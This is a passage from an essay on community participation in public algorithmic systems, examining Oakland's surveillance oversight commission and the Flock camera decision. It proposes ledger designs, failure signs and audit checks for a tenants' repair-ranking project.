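In Oakland, participation partly escaped the trap. Residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions: a binding "no" written into law before any consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and a yearly review.

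The law supports three of these better than the first. Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), the commission recommends and the council decides. The council must first find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no alternative would work as well with less harm. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one. The ordinance does ban predictive policing and most remote biometric surveillance outright. For everything else, residents get a hearing and a public finding, and anyone can sue over a violation.

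According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, the commission voted 4 to 2 in October 2025 against a police plan to expand the network of licence plate cameras made by Flock Safety, and a council committee then split 2 to 2. In December, after hearing 145 speakers, the full council approved the plan 7 to 1, adding limits on data sharing and five independent audits during the two-year contract. The objections probably helped to produce those safeguards, but they did not stop the plan.

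Eight months later, nobody had signed the contract. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who had regularly asked the police about it said no one seemed to know why. The police were still using the existing cameras, but the extra ones had not arrived. The five audits were tied to the term of the unsigned contract. Anyone who had checked only the council's vote would have thought the extra cameras and the safeguards were in place.

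The yearly review has had mixed results. Because the police had to report how much data they collected, residents learned that the cameras had captured about 638 million plates in 2025. But draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that the commission passed six annual reports at one meeting in June, all by 5 to 0 and with nearly the same finding that benefits outweigh costs. For four of them, the minutes record no discussion. The entry for public comment is blank, so it is unclear whether anyone spoke. The next meeting's agenda included an item on allegations that two intelligence networks had accessed the Flock data unlawfully.

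Critics went to court when the city did not comply. In November 2025 the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city, alleging failures by the police department (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract*, 2025). Plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those documents.

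Oakland's experience suggests that a rule made in advance can force an institution to ask questions, answer them in public and publish figures it would rather not discuss, but someone still needs paid time to read those figures.

### Whether a ledger falls into the trap

Pandey and Saxena expect more refined records to filter in the same way. The ledger is a fair test of this because it is about as refined as such records get. It lists prompts, labels, interview excerpts, reasons given in workshops, and incident reports as types of contribution, but not refusals or calls to stop. A team could file "this should not exist" as a workshop reason, but the ledger is built around changes and tests, and no test can show that a system has stopped existing.

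Vouchers come closer because they let a steward halt something. But in Mushkani's example, the pause lasts only until the model passes the test, so the steward can require a fix but has no obvious way to refuse permanently. The required details of a contribution also don't include a reply. If the team ignores a comment, the ledger shows an entry with no links, and an auditor could find that entry but not the reason the comment was ignored.

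These gaps are easy to close. A team could add an entry type for calls to stop, with only two outcomes: "stopped", or "continued", followed by who decided and why. It could also require a reply to every contribution. Official records can therefore hold such demands, contrary to the strong version of the argument. Pandey and Saxena themselves want agencies to publicly document demands for non-deployment.

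Their more modest claim is more convincing. Whoever designs the form decides what will be easy to record, and agencies usually design their own forms. They say they would be refuted by a single case in which good co-design gave a community real accountability over a deployed public system without outside legal authority, and they found none in the literature they reviewed. This test excludes projects that stopped before deployment and volunteer projects such as Masakhane, where participants had a say without needing a law to give them one.

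On Millbrook, the tenants' association should draft the categories with the engagement officer before the first meeting, and every form should have a box for "none of these".

### Signs that participation failed

The clearest sign that participation had no influence is that no decision changed. But that can also happen because tenants liked the plan, so it is more useful to count the requests that the team did not want to accept. If tenants made 12 of those and the association accepted none, the meetings did not change anything that tenants and the team disagreed about.

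Another sign is that objections are recorded as feature requests. A tenant says, "I don't want a computer deciding whether my ceiling matters," and the summary reads, "Tenant would like more transparency." Someone from the tenants' association can check for this by comparing ten summaries with the tenants' original words.

It is also a bad sign if only satisfied people stayed to the end. Suppose 20 of the 24 tenants who ranked the repair criteria answer a closing survey, and 17 of them call the process worthwhile. The association could report 85%. Counting the four who left, the share is between 71% and 88%, which still looks fine. But all four came from the most dilapidated blocks, which had eight tenants in the group. If two of the four who stayed from those blocks were satisfied, the share there could be anything from 25% to 75%, so we can learn very little from the survey about the people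 with the worst homes.

### Who can check

The tenants' association should keep its own list of requests, because participants know best what the official record leaves out. Suppose the official record has 60 requests, the tenants' list has 40, and 30 appear in both. A standard statistical estimate of the total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, which would mean the official record misses about 20. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but a loud complaint probably reached both, so the real number missing is likely to be higher.

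The ten requests that only the tenants wrote down are more informative than the total. If eight of them oppose the ranking itself, but only three of the 30 requests in both records do, the official record is filtering out opposition. Comparing the two records tests for the legibility trap more directly than using official documents alone.

An outside reviewer has distance from the project and some technical skill, but needs the right criteria. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives a team credit if it has "meaningfully incorporated most of their useful and valid input". Under that criterion, somebody still has to decide which input is valid, and a call to scrap the model can't be incorporated into it. A reviewer should also grade the replies and talk to some participants without the team present. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani found persistent gaps in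 corroboration by a third source among the 131 projects. The atlas built from them lets people dispute an entry or ask for sensitive details to be removed.

A funder has the most leverage but usually the least time, so it can ask for a random sample of entries and check that each has a reply and a result. If 6 of the 60 entries have no reply, a sample of 10 has a 68% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has a 92% chance. The city that pays for the Millbrook project could hold back the last £15,000 of its grant until an outside reader has done this check. Payment should depend on whether the replies exist, not on how many requests the association accepted or how happy people were. Otherwise the association would have a reason to keep awkward requests out of the record.

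### Asking participants, and telling them what happened

High satisfaction scores prove little, as Mansuri and Rao's review showed, so the questions should be specific: "What did you ask for? What happened to it? Was there anything you decided not to say?" The interviewer can compare the first two answers with the record. The third question is the only way to learn about objections that were never recorded. Someone from the law centre should ask these questions once during the pilot and again six months later, when tenants know how the ranking affects them.

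Before the association publishes its account, participants should have two weeks to correct it and add any dissent. Every household on Millbrook should then get a single page, in the languages people there read, listing what tenants asked for, what the association did, what it refused and why, and how the model did in the tenants' own tests. This includes those who declined, since the association is deciding about their repairs too. The law centre can send the page to the four tenants who left, with a written answer to their July request.
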